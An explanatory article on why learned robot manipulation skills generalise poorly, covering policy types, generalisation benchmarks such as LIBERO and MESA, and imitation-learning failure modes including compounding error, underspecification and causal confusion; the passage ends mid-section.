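# Why robot motor skills generalise poorly without common-sense knowledge, and what internal representations contribute

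## What does it mean for a robot's motor skill to generalise?

A motor skill is a short physical behaviour such as grasping, pushing, pouring or stepping. Factory robots have done these things precisely for decades, largely because engineers arrange the surroundings to suit them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes the production line as "designed to admit no surprises". A kitchen is much less predictable, so in much current work on manipulation (the handling of objects with an arm and a gripper), robots learn their skills from data. A learned skill generalises when it still succeeds in situations that differ from those in the training data.

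Suppose a robot arm has learned to pick up one white mug. During training, the mug stood on a bare table in full view of the camera, and the gripper always closed on the handle. The robot now has three new tasks: pick up a different mug, pick up the white mug when a box stands in front of it, and pick up the white mug by the body so that a person can take the handle. Most people would do all three without noticing that they were different problems.

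### Policy, skill and task

The robot learns a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses and an instruction into its next actions. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) write the policy as π(a | o, l), the probability of each possible action a given one or more recent camera images o and an instruction in words l.

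Each action is small. In RT-2, a Google model from 2023, an action is a string of eight numbers (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). Three set the gripper's position, three set its rotation, one sets how far it opens, and one indicates whether the attempt is over. The arm moves a few inches, the camera supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times for one task. Newer policies often output a batch of actions, called a chunk, at once. Policies from Physical Intelligence, a start-up co-founded by former Google roboticists, output 50 actions at a time, which cover one second of movement. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that the longer the robot follows a chunk before taking in a new image, the more out of date the information behind each movement becomes. If somebody nudges the mug half a second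 into a chunk, the gripper may miss it.

A robot's behaviour can be divided into three levels. The lowest is joint control, where a controller converts a target for the gripper into motor commands and keeps correcting the error. This loop runs fast. On the small drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the flight controller runs at around 200 cycles a second, while the planned path updates about ten times a second and the map of the surroundings about twice. The next level is the motor skill, in which the robot reaches for the mug, closes the gripper and lifts. The highest level is the whole task, such as finding a cup, washing it and putting it in a given place. At this level, something has to choose the skills, order them and check that each one worked.

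Watching a robot fail rarely shows which level caused the failure. Gao, Gautam and colleagues describe a gripper that closes without securing the cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been a poor one for that cup, or the robot may have made a good grasp too late. Every movement can also go well and still leave the cup dirty, so whether the cup is clean has to be tested separately.

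The levels are functions, and one network can perform more than one. Before RT-2, Google's PaLM-E model produced English commands such as "move the blue block to the left", and a second, smaller model on the robot turned them into movements. Lee recounts that the RT-2 team deleted the smaller model and trained the large one to output the actions.

### How a robot acquires a skill

Imitation learning means training a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Typically, a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the images and commands. Training then adjusts the policy's network until its output matches the recording. One objective is to minimise the sum of |â − a|, the absolute difference between each number the policy predicts and the corresponding number in the person's command. This objective doesn't refer to mugs or handles, so a policy that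 copies the movements scores well whatever the person's reason for making them. Demonstrations are also slow to gather. According to Lee, workers spent 17 months steering 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations for RT-2.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a demonstrator. The robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward, say 1 when the mug leaves the table and 0 otherwise, and training makes the actions that lead to more total reward more likely. Gammelli and colleagues list the difficulties of this approach. The reward may come only at the end of a long sequence, which makes it hard to work out which actions led to it. The robot must also split its attempts between trying new actions and repeating those that already work. Standard methods that learn by trial and error alone need a great many attempts, which take time on a real arm and sometimes break the mug. They also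 produce a policy for only one reward function, and so for only one task.

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a narrower dataset. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes fine-tuning the company's general robot model on household challenges proposed by an outside roboticist, including using a key and washing a greasy pan. Most of the challenges needed under nine hours of new data, and the resulting policies succeeded 52% of the time on average. Success after fine-tuning is weaker evidence of generalisation than zero-shot success, where the robot has had no training on the task.

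### Three kinds of model

A vision-language model (VLM), such as PaLM-E, learns from images and text, mostly from the web, and answers in text. Given a photograph of the table, it can identify the mug and which side the handle is on, and describe how people usually hold one. But a gripper can't execute that description until something translates it into motor commands.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy made by training a VLM further on robot data so that it outputs actions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues divide it into a backbone, which encodes the images and the instruction, and an action head, which produces the movements. RT-2 outputs its actions as tokens, the units in which a language model writes text, while other VLAs use a separate network that generates continuous values. Developers hope that knowledge from the web will carry over into movement. In one demonstration,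 the RT-2 team put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside photographs of celebrities and asked the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although a team member told an interviewer that the robot data had never included her. Carrying an object across a counter, however, was probably close to what the training demonstrations already contained. That matters for the first of the mug jobs because, as the *Physical AI* survey notes, "recognizing a new cup does not establish how to grip it".

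A world-action model (WAM) is a policy trained to predict future video or states as well as actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes it from a world model, which predicts what will follow from a given action but cannot by itself run a robot. In the paper's notation, a WAM takes the present image o and an instruction l, and samples the next several images ô and the accompanying actions a from p(ô, a | o, l). A vision-language-action model (VLA) yields only the actions. WAM designs vary in how tightly they join the two outputs. Some generate a whole video of the gripper lifting the mug and have a second model infer the movements from it. Others use the video model's internal features instead of a finished video, or generate video and actions together. Still others predict video only as an extra training task and drop that part when the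 robot runs.

### Visual, semantic and behavioural change

The claim that a robot's skill "works on new mugs" is vague unless it specifies what was new. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues try to make such claims more precise with a taxonomy. They start from a base task, which consists of a range of starting situations, an instruction and a test of success, and then alter it. A change is visual if it alters the initial images the policy receives, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. A change can be one, two or all three of these, which gives seven combinations.

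| Change to the mug task | Image | Instruction | Movement needed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mug is blue | new | same | same | visual |
| "Pick up something I can drink from" | same | new | same | semantic |
| The mug looks the same but is much heavier | same | same | new | behavioural |
| The mug is wider, with a smaller handle | new | same | new | visual and behavioural |
| "Push the mug" | same | new | new | semantic and behavioural |
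| "Pick up the white mug" becomes "pick up the blue mug", and the mug is now blue | new | new | same | visual and semantic |
| A tin jug replaces the mug, and the instruction names it | new | new | new | all three |

Within these combinations they list 22 finer axes, such as camera viewpoint, object shape or the rephrasing of an instruction. They measure change from a base task rather than from all the training data, because with a large dataset it is hard to say what counts as new. A different mug is a big change for an arm trained with only one mug, but it may not be for a model trained on thousands of hours of demonstrations.

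The first mug job is therefore a family of jobs that spans most of the table. The mug behind the box is harder to classify. If part of the mug is visible and the same reach still works, the change is purely visual, and the taxonomy lists partial occlusion under viewpoint. If the box also blocks the arm, the change is behavioural too. If the box hides the mug completely, the current image doesn't show it, and an expert would look behind the box or move it. None of the taxonomy's example factors covers that case. A robot whose camera had recorded somebody putting the mug there could still succeed if it kept some information from the earlier images. It would then have an internal representation, a state inside the system that carries information about the world and that the system's behaviour depends on. Researchers dispute how much internal representation a robot needs.

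In the third job, the scene need not change. The taxonomy has an axis for human affordances (an affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a given body, as a handle allows gripping), but this axis is classed as purely semantic change, where the movement stays the same. To hand over a mug handle-first, the robot has to shift its grip from the handle to the mug's body, so by the taxonomy's own definitions the change is both semantic and behavioural. The wording of the request also matters. If the person says "Pass me the mug" instead of "Hold it by the body", the robot has to work out the grip from common-sense knowledge, which is everyday knowledge of how objects behave, what they are for and what people want done with them.

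Gao, Belkhale and colleagues tested whether these categories reflect how policies behave by checking whether models that do well on one axis also do well on others. The average correlation was 0.84 between pairs of visual axes, 0.87 between axes that combine semantic and behavioural change, and 0.02 between axes from different categories. These figures are rough because they come from only a handful of models, but they suggest that a policy's robustness to a new table colour does not predict how it will handle a new instruction. Unlike the axes in other categories, the purely semantic axes did not correlate with one another (−0.07), so coping with a reworded request and picking out an object by its properties seem to be separate abilities, even though they are in the same category.

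The taxonomy considers only one change at a time and covers mostly short tasks, whereas in a new kitchen the mug, the counter height and the wording of the request all change at once.

### Moravec's paradox

The gap between what is hard for people and what is hard for robots is known as Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) observed that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old child. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that in the early 1970s, programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table.

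Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, animals have had to see and move to survive, and large parts of the human brain have become efficient at it. People don't find these abilities impressive because everyone has them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and on this account it seems difficult only because people are not very good at it yet. Moravec counted common sense among the things that are hard for machines, along with perception and movement. He remarked that a medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, since it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

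Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither group interesting, and the tasks that remain will naturally look like a paradox. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning about open-ended situations may depend on the older machinery and may not be a separate skill. He notes that computer vision was a stock example of the paradox until deep learning improved it dramatically around 2012. These are good reasons not to use the paradox to predict what robots will be unable to do, but the original observation still holds, since the robots of the 1970s did spend hours on tasks involving a few blocks.

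Physical Intelligence instead attributes the paradox to a shortage of data, an explanation that is easier to test. People do not write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, partly because everyone already knows and partly because nobody can put it into words, so a model trained on the web never encounters it. To check how much robot data mattered, the company fine-tuned an ordinary VLM and gave it the same household challenges as its robot model. The VLM completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress, compared with 72% for the model with large-scale robot training. This is decent evidence that web knowledge alone was not enough for these skills, but it doesn't show whether robot data alone would be.

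## How well do trained robot policies cope with new situations?

Trained policies perform almost perfectly on the most widely used simulated tasks, but much worse when something about those tasks changes. How much worse depends on what changes and how the test works.

### LIBERO and its altered versions

LIBERO (Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 130 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer, with human demonstrations. Researchers usually fine-tune a policy on the demonstrations for 40 of these tasks, then test it on the same 40, with the same objects in slightly different starting positions. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best policies now succeed in more than 98% of attempts.

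Two teams have altered the tasks to find out how models achieve such scores. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% on the original tasks scored as low as 0% on the altered ones. Some made the same grasping movement even after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object, and some behaved no differently when the instruction was gibberish.

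In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei and colleagues varied the object layout, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image noise. The models were most sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting pose, and modest changes cut success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction made little difference because the models largely ignored it.

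A policy can ignore its instructions and still score well because the scene often reveals the task. If a certain arrangement of mug, plate and drawer always came with the same instruction in training, the policy can identify the task from the image alone. Similarly, when the mug always stands in nearly the same place, a policy that reaches for the usual spot scores as well as one that finds the mug. A score of 98% on LIBERO therefore shows that a policy has learned the benchmark's 40 tasks, but is almost no evidence that it can do a new one.

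The zero scores should also be read with caution. Wilcox and colleagues point out that the altered versions of LIBERO keep the original training data, which policies easily overfit, matching it so closely that they work on little else. A model that scores zero after fine-tuning on such a narrow dataset might do better after broader training. Some models also score above zero. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a study from Apple, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) report a score of 34.9% for a fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on a version of LIBERO-PRO that changes positions and instructions. They also found that the automatic marking is sometimes stricter than the instructions, which don't specify which side of the stove counts as the front or how far a drawer has to open.

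### RoboLab-120

RoboLab-120, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2026, is further from the policies' training. Its 120 simulated tasks variously depend on what objects look like, how they relate to one another and the order of steps. The benchmark supplies no training demonstrations. Policies tested on it have typically been trained on DROID, a large collection of demonstrations on real robot arms, so they have to handle both unfamiliar scenes and simulated images.

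Bagherieh and colleagues report that the best VLA on the public leaderboard succeeds in 49.2% of attempts and the best WAM, FLUX 3 Action, in 42.9%. The top trained policy of any kind, Lakeside, succeeds in 51.0%.

Every task also comes with a vague and a specific version of the instruction. Changing only the wording from specific to vague reduced FLUX 3 Action's success rate by about a third, from 42.9% to 28.4%, and π0.5's by nearly half, from 28.0% to 15.2%. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the models failed to work out what the person meant or struggled with phrasing unlike that in their training data. FLUX 3 Action's score on vague instructions comes from Apple's run of the publicly released model, since the leaderboard doesn't include one.

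Some failures on RoboLab-120 come from flaws in the benchmark. Apple tested a general-purpose AI model that commands the arm directly, and traced 121 of its 173 failures on the standard instructions to objects that an ordinary gripper could not hold or to a checker that rejected correct results. Trained policies presumably fail some attempts for the same reasons. But these flaws can't explain most of their failures, because Apple's system succeeded in 85.6% of attempts on the same tasks.

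A low score on RoboLab-120 leaves open which of the many unfamiliar things caused the trouble.

### MESA

Wilcox and colleagues built MESA to vary one factor at a time. They fine-tuned several policies on 7,000 simulated demonstrations of 70 tasks for a single arm, and on 6,833 demonstrations of 57 tasks for a pair of arms. Every scene has its own layout and set of extra objects. It also contains several objects and destinations the policy has practised with, so the policy can't work out the task from the picture without the instruction.

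They then ran five tests, with 50 attempts at each task. The table gives the results for π0.5, which had the highest average of the seven policies they trained. (The seven don't include π0.7, Physical Intelligence's newer model.)

| Test | What is new | Success, one arm | Success, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | Only the layout and the extra objects | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Spatial | The target starts on the half of the table not used in training; with two arms, the arms swap roles | 68.6% | 70.5% |
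| Object instance | A different example of a familiar kind of object | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| Composition | Practised steps in a new combination | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Object category | A kind of object absent from the fine-tuning data | 26.4% | 18.6% |

Even on MESA's familiar tasks, scores are well below the 98% that policies reach on LIBERO. MESA's tasks may be harder, but its scenes also make it difficult to score well by relying on where objects usually are or how the scene usually looks.

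The spatial scores look better than the familiar ones only because the tests contain different tasks. With one arm, the spatial test has 10 tasks and the familiar test has 70. When Wilcox and colleagues compared matching tasks, policies generally did worse with objects in new positions. The drop was large for π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6, but fairly small for π0.5, the successor to π0. New object instances lowered the policies' scores more evenly.

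The composition test has no matching set of familiar tasks, so the size of its effect is less certain. Some of its tasks pair familiar objects in new ways. For example, a robot that has practised putting apples on plates and mugs on shelves must put an apple on a shelf. Other tasks are longer than any in training, such as two pick-and-place jobs in a row. Length alone would lower the score, because a policy that completes one step 63% of the time would complete two only about 40% of the time, even if combining them added no difficulty.

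More variety in the fine-tuning data did not help much. The team added ten demonstrations from each of 736 further tasks, which used the same verbs with different objects, and kept the number of training steps the same. None of π0.5's five scores changed significantly. The only clear gain was π0's rise from 42.2% to 54.4% on the spatial test. Earlier training mattered more, since π0.5 with ten demonstrations per task consistently beat π0 with a hundred. The extra tasks might have helped more with longer training.

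### Results on real robots

MESA is entirely simulated and covers mostly pick-and-place tasks and simple moving parts such as drawers. For real robots, the broadest independent comparison is RoboArena, which Atreya and colleagues set up in 2025 with evaluators at seven academic institutions. The evaluators all use the same type of arm, but each chooses the scene and the task, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and judges which did better. Because the evaluators keep inventing tasks, developers can't train for the specific test tasks as they can with LIBERO.

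RoboArena combines these judgements into ratings like those of chess players. Wilcox and colleagues list π0.5 at 1594, π0-FAST (a variant of π0) at 1564, and π0 itself at 1449. A version of π0 without the large-scale robot pretraining is rated 1527, higher than the original. By the usual chess formula, π0.5's 67-point lead over that version means it should win about 60% of their head-to-head comparisons. The order is broadly the same as in MESA, which suggests that MESA results are relevant outside simulation.

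Ratings of this kind show which policy is better but not how often either one succeeds, so the highest-rated policy could still fail at most of the tasks evaluators give it.

Bagherieh and colleagues tested FLUX 3 Action and π0.5 on real hardware, using an arm and cameras similar to DROID's. Each policy attempted 12 tasks, nine times per task. FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 49 of its 108 trials (45.4%) and π0.5 in 30 (27.8%). Both put a cube and a banana in a bowl every time, but neither ever put all the lemons and the orange on a plate, which also consists of picking up objects and putting them down. When asked to put all the tools except the hammer in a bin, π0.5 succeeded three times and FLUX 3 Action twice, and both sometimes picked up the hammer.

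Apple chose these tasks and used them to show the advantages of its own system. That system could recover from errors in the arm's controller, while the same errors ended a trial for the other two systems. The overall totals may therefore be somewhat unfair to the trained policies. The contrast between the banana and the lemons is harder to explain this way, because the same policy on the same arm did one task perfectly and failed completely at the other.

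Google DeepMind's results look much better. In November 2026 the company released Gemini Robotics 2.5, its most capable VLA according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks and that success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier model, depending on the type of task. Success rates rose from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, from 5% to 100% for serving pastries with tongs, and from 0% to 40% for folding trousers. In a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running the model sorted car parts with 96% success.

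These are large gains in dexterity, but none of the figures separates familiar objects or rooms from new ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page claims the model can adapt "to suit all sorts of situations", but gives no number. The factory job was also narrow. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes the robot taking metal brackets out of bulk bins and placing them in containers in the order the line needed. The company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long the pilot lasted. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said performance had improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and had dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. This is some evidence that the skill transferred to new surroundings, though the task stayed the same.

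*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes demonstrated capability from reliability, which depends on how a policy handles variation and accumulating errors once it is in use. The trouser-folding result is evidence of capability. Measuring reliability would require testing the model on trousers and tables it had not seen.

### Which changes hurt most

Unfamiliar kinds of object lowered performance the most for almost every policy in MESA. To find out why, Wilcox and colleagues counted how often a policy completed a task other than the one instructed, such as moving the wrong object to the wrong place. They define the language-following rate as L = S / (S + D), where S is the share of attempts in which the policy completed the right task and D is the share in which it completed a wrong one. The rate excludes attempts in which the policy completed no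 task.

With one arm, π0.5 had a language-following rate of 87.6% on familiar tasks and 44.1% with new kinds of object. Putting these rates and the success rates into the formula for D gives a rough estimate of how often π0.5 did the wrong task, which was about 9% of attempts on familiar tasks and 33% with new kinds of object. With the new kinds, it did the wrong task more often than the right one. In the wrong-task attempts, the arm moved competently but the policy had picked the wrong object to move.

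With new combinations of steps, by contrast, π0.5's language-following rate stayed at 81.5%, but the policy completed no task in about 43% of attempts. In those attempts, it may have misunderstood the instruction, fumbled the movement or both.

Changes that require new, precise contact are also hard. In the two-arm version of MESA, most policies performed fairly well when the other arm had to do the reaching or when a handover went in the opposite direction. They did much worse when the other arm had to operate a hinged or sliding part. An error of one centimetre is often enough to make a pull on a small handle fail, though a reach can still succeed.

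Rewording the instructions made little difference in LIBERO-Plus but a large one in RoboLab-120. These results are compatible because policies can more easily succeed in LIBERO while barely using the instruction, and rewording has little effect on such policies. The effect of moving the camera probably also depends on training, since a policy that has seen a table from only one angle has had no reason to learn what it looks like from others. The order of difficulty in MESA may therefore not hold for a policy with different training data, and MESA does not test camera angle separately.

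## Why does learning from demonstrations produce skills that break?

Most of the policies in these tests learned by imitation, also called behaviour cloning. Training taught them to match recorded actions, while the tests measured whether the robot could finish the job on its own. A policy can match the recordings well and still fail at the job, because small errors can carry the robot into situations the demonstrator never encountered. The policy may also have learned a different rule from the demonstrator's, one that fits the recordings but may fail when the mug, the camera or the instruction changes.

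### Compounding error

A robot's mistakes affect what it sees next, whereas a program that labels photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of the mug, the next camera image shows it there. The demonstrator didn't drift, so the demonstrations may contain few images like that, which makes the policy more likely to make another mistake.

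Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put an upper limit on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations in the expert's own attempts. The limit can be derived as follows:

- Until its first mistake, the policy has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in situations that the expert visits. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the policy's error rate at that step of the expert's attempts.
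- After the first mistake, assume the worst, which is that every remaining step costs 1. The mistake then adds at most T − t + 1 to the total cost, and this is never more than T.
- The error rates ε_t average ε, so over T steps they add up to Tε. Multiplying by the maximum damage T gives an extra cost of at most T²ε.

In symbols, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε, where J is the expected total cost, π is the learned policy and π* is the expert.

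At 50 actions a second, a task of 300 steps takes six seconds. If a policy has an average error rate of 0.001 per step and each mistake spoils only its own step, the robot loses an average of 0.3 steps per attempt. If mistakes can also spoil later steps, the bound allows an average loss of up to 90 steps. The loss reaches 90 only if all the risk falls on the first step, with a 30% chance that the robot starts wrongly and gets all 300 steps wrong. If the risk is the same at every step, the limit is about 45.

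The bound describes the worst case, not a typical robot, and it ignores recovery from mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that some problems reach this worst case. It also shows that the policy loses at most uTε extra steps if the expert could recover from any single mistake by losing no more than u steps. Here ε must be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. With u = 5, the bound falls from 90 lost steps to 1.5.

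The bound assumes that the robot starts the same task in the same surroundings as the demonstrator, so a policy can run into unfamiliar situations even when nobody has changed the objects or the room. An unfamiliar mug would presumably make matters worse by raising the error rate from the first step.

#### Continuous actions

Ross and Bagnell's bound treats each action as either right or wrong, which suits a game with a few possible moves. But a robot's action is usually a set of continuous numbers. If the expert moved the gripper 10 millimetres and the policy moves it 10.02, the policy's action counts as wrong. ε is then close to 1, and the bound is useless.

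Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that on some tasks, a policy's error when it runs exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the expert is simple and the physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of a nudge dies away by itself. As an illustration of exponential growth, an error that grew by 5% at every step would be over two million times larger after 300 steps.

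In the proof, the robot might be in either of two systems, and there are too few demonstrations to tell which. Each system has its own expert, whose corrections steady that system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not match the expert's actions. A policy that does match them risks making the wrong corrections, which turn small errors into large ones. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing produced larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy.

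This result applies when the learner does not know how the system responds to commands and the policy reacts smoothly to the current state, with either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. It need not apply to policies that output chunks of actions, or to diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Both did better in the simulation. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also prevent the problem. But if the system is unstable, meaning that small disturbances grow on their own, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

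Foster and colleagues reached a more optimistic result in 2024. As Simchowitz and colleagues summarise it, task length may do no harm if training minimises the log-loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. The proof requires the policy's action probabilities to be very close to the expert's. That is feasible for discrete choices such as words, but not for an expert who makes one exact movement out of a continuous range. The two results are therefore compatible, and the pessimistic one applies more closely to a robot arm.

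#### Remedies for compounding error

Policies that predict one action at a time often do very badly. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports that the basic version succeeded in 0.5% of attempts across 51 manipulation tasks, and the best of five improved versions in 9.8%. The paper attributes this to compounding error, although success rates alone can't rule out other causes.

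Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy runs, the expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reached, and the policy trains again on the old and new examples together. As this cycle repeats, the data come to include the situations the policy drifts into, and in favourable cases its accumulated error grows in proportion to T instead of T². However, the expert has to remain available. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that this isn't always necessary, because adding noise to the expert's movements during recording also produces examples of recovery.

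Action chunking is the more common remedy. A policy that commits to 25 actions at a time makes only 12 decisions in 300 steps, so it has fewer chances to react badly to its own errors. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested chunking in simulation with scripted demonstrators that mimic human habits. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies with 25-action chunks worked. The demonstrators could generate unlimited fresh data, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure.

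Compounding error doesn't fully explain it either. Park and Levine also trained a policy that acted at every step but saw the scene with a random delay of up to nine steps. This policy had as many chances to compound its errors as the policies that failed. It still performed well, though not as well as chunking.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the benefit of chunking to the way people demonstrate. People pause and realign for reasons that don't appear in the last couple of camera images. A policy that sees only two images can't tell how long it has been pausing, so it may never start moving again, whereas executing a chunk of actions gets it past the pause. The team tested this by training policies to attach a leg to a table from the demonstrations of two scripted demonstrators. One acted only on what the policy could see,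 and the other had hidden plans and pauses. Policies that copied the first did best when they took in new images after every action, while those that copied the second did best with longer chunks.

In the same experiments, compounding error affected the best chunk length strongly with 100 demonstrations but only modestly with 200 or more. Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections fixed missed insertions, but they didn't stop policies trained on the second demonstrator from repeatedly realigning the leg. Compounding error is a problem, but it may not be the main one when there is a reasonable amount of data.

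### Underspecification

Extra demonstrations can't show a policy which rule to follow if several rules fit every demonstration. Suppose a robot has learned in only two scenes. On a wooden table, the mug is always on the left and the bowl on the right, and the instruction is "pick up the mug". On a metal table, the positions are swapped and the instruction is "pick up the bowl". The table below shows what the robot would pick up under three rules.

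| Situation | Take the named object | Wooden table: mug; metal table: bowl | Take the object on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: wooden table, mug on the left, "pick up the mug" | mug | mug | mug |
| Training: metal table, bowl on the left, "pick up the bowl" | bowl | bowl | bowl |
| Test: wooden table, mug on the left, "pick up the bowl" | bowl | mug | mug |
| Test: wooden table, mug on the right, "pick up the mug" | mug | mug | bowl |

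All three rules fit the training demonstrations perfectly, and a thousand more demonstrations in the same two scenes wouldn't change that. The data don't determine which rule the policy should learn, a problem called underspecification. A single demonstration of the first test situation would rule out both wrong rules.

Two papers, *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026), calculate how little a policy's training loss rises when it ignores its instructions. Let H(l | v) be the uncertainty that remains about the instruction l once the scene v is known. Under log-loss, the best policy that uses only the scene has a training loss at most H(l | v) higher than that of the best policy that also uses the instruction. In the example with two tables, H(l | v) is zero, so ignoring the instruction does not increase the training loss. If 1% of the demonstrations on each table used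 the other instruction, H(l | v) would be about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if both instructions were equally common.

*APT* adds that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, tends to learn the rule that ignores the instruction, because that rule is simpler. This is plausible and would explain why some policies on LIBERO behaved the same when the instruction was gibberish, but the bound doesn't prove it. *LangForce* (2026) concludes that standard imitation learning can't solve the problem, but that holds only if the dataset is fixed, since recording both instructions in every scene would raise H(l | v).

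Park and Levine found direct evidence that policies with the same training score can learn different rules. They gave several policies identical information and unlimited data, but multiplied the position coordinates by 0.1 for one policy and by 10 for another. The policies' training and validation errors were almost indistinguishable, yet their success rates differed substantially. They also differed in how closely their actions matched the scripted demonstrator's in the situations they reached when run. The scale of the inputs affected how the policies generalised, even though it carried no information about the task.

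### Causal confusion

Sometimes the expert's own action produces the misleading cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict most of the driver's braking from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts braking. A network that learns from the same images with the dashboard masked has to use a pedestrian in the road as its cue instead, and it drives well.

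This is causal confusion, in which a policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as the reason for it. Testing the policy on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, because the expert still does the braking in those recordings, so the light still comes on at the right times.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in video games and simple control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the input, shown in the games as a small number on the screen. Policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the number lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the game score.

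They also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other policy, and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision counts varied widely.

A robot arm can have the same problem without a dashboard. Its movements are smooth, so each action closely resembles the one before, and a policy given recent observations may learn to repeat its previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A copycat policy would do well on recordings of a gripper that is already closing, but might never start to close the gripper itself.

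The evidence on whether history hurts robot policies is mixed. Park and Levine found that policies with access to earlier states fitted the demonstrations better but performed worse, even with unlimited data. They suggest that the policies may have copied their previous actions, or that a larger input gives a policy more ways to meet something unfamiliar. History helped in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations of the table-leg task, the best policies saw 12 to 20 past images and succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best policy that saw two. The studies used different tasks, inputs and networks, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results, but they suggest that history is not harmful in itself.

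Researchers also disagree about whether to describe the problem as causal. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some attribute the problem to covariate shift, the change in situations that follows when the policy's actions replace the expert's. The two accounts overlap, since the brake light causes errors only once the network is driving. The paper finds that each case has so far needed its own fix or a burdensome return to the expert. It also describes a shortcut in which copying an input solves the training problem exactly, so no amount of data removes it.

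To solve this, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its input variables, then try out different subsets and keep those that earn the most reward. On two control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of attempts. But the method needs a safe way to experiment and inputs that separate into meaningful variables, which camera images don't do on their own.

### Shortcuts in fragmented datasets

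A shortcut is a cue, such as the colour of the table in the example above, that predicts the right action in the training data but not outside it. Even large, varied robot datasets can contain shortcuts, because many consist of smaller collections from different laboratories, each with its own room, camera position and list of tasks.

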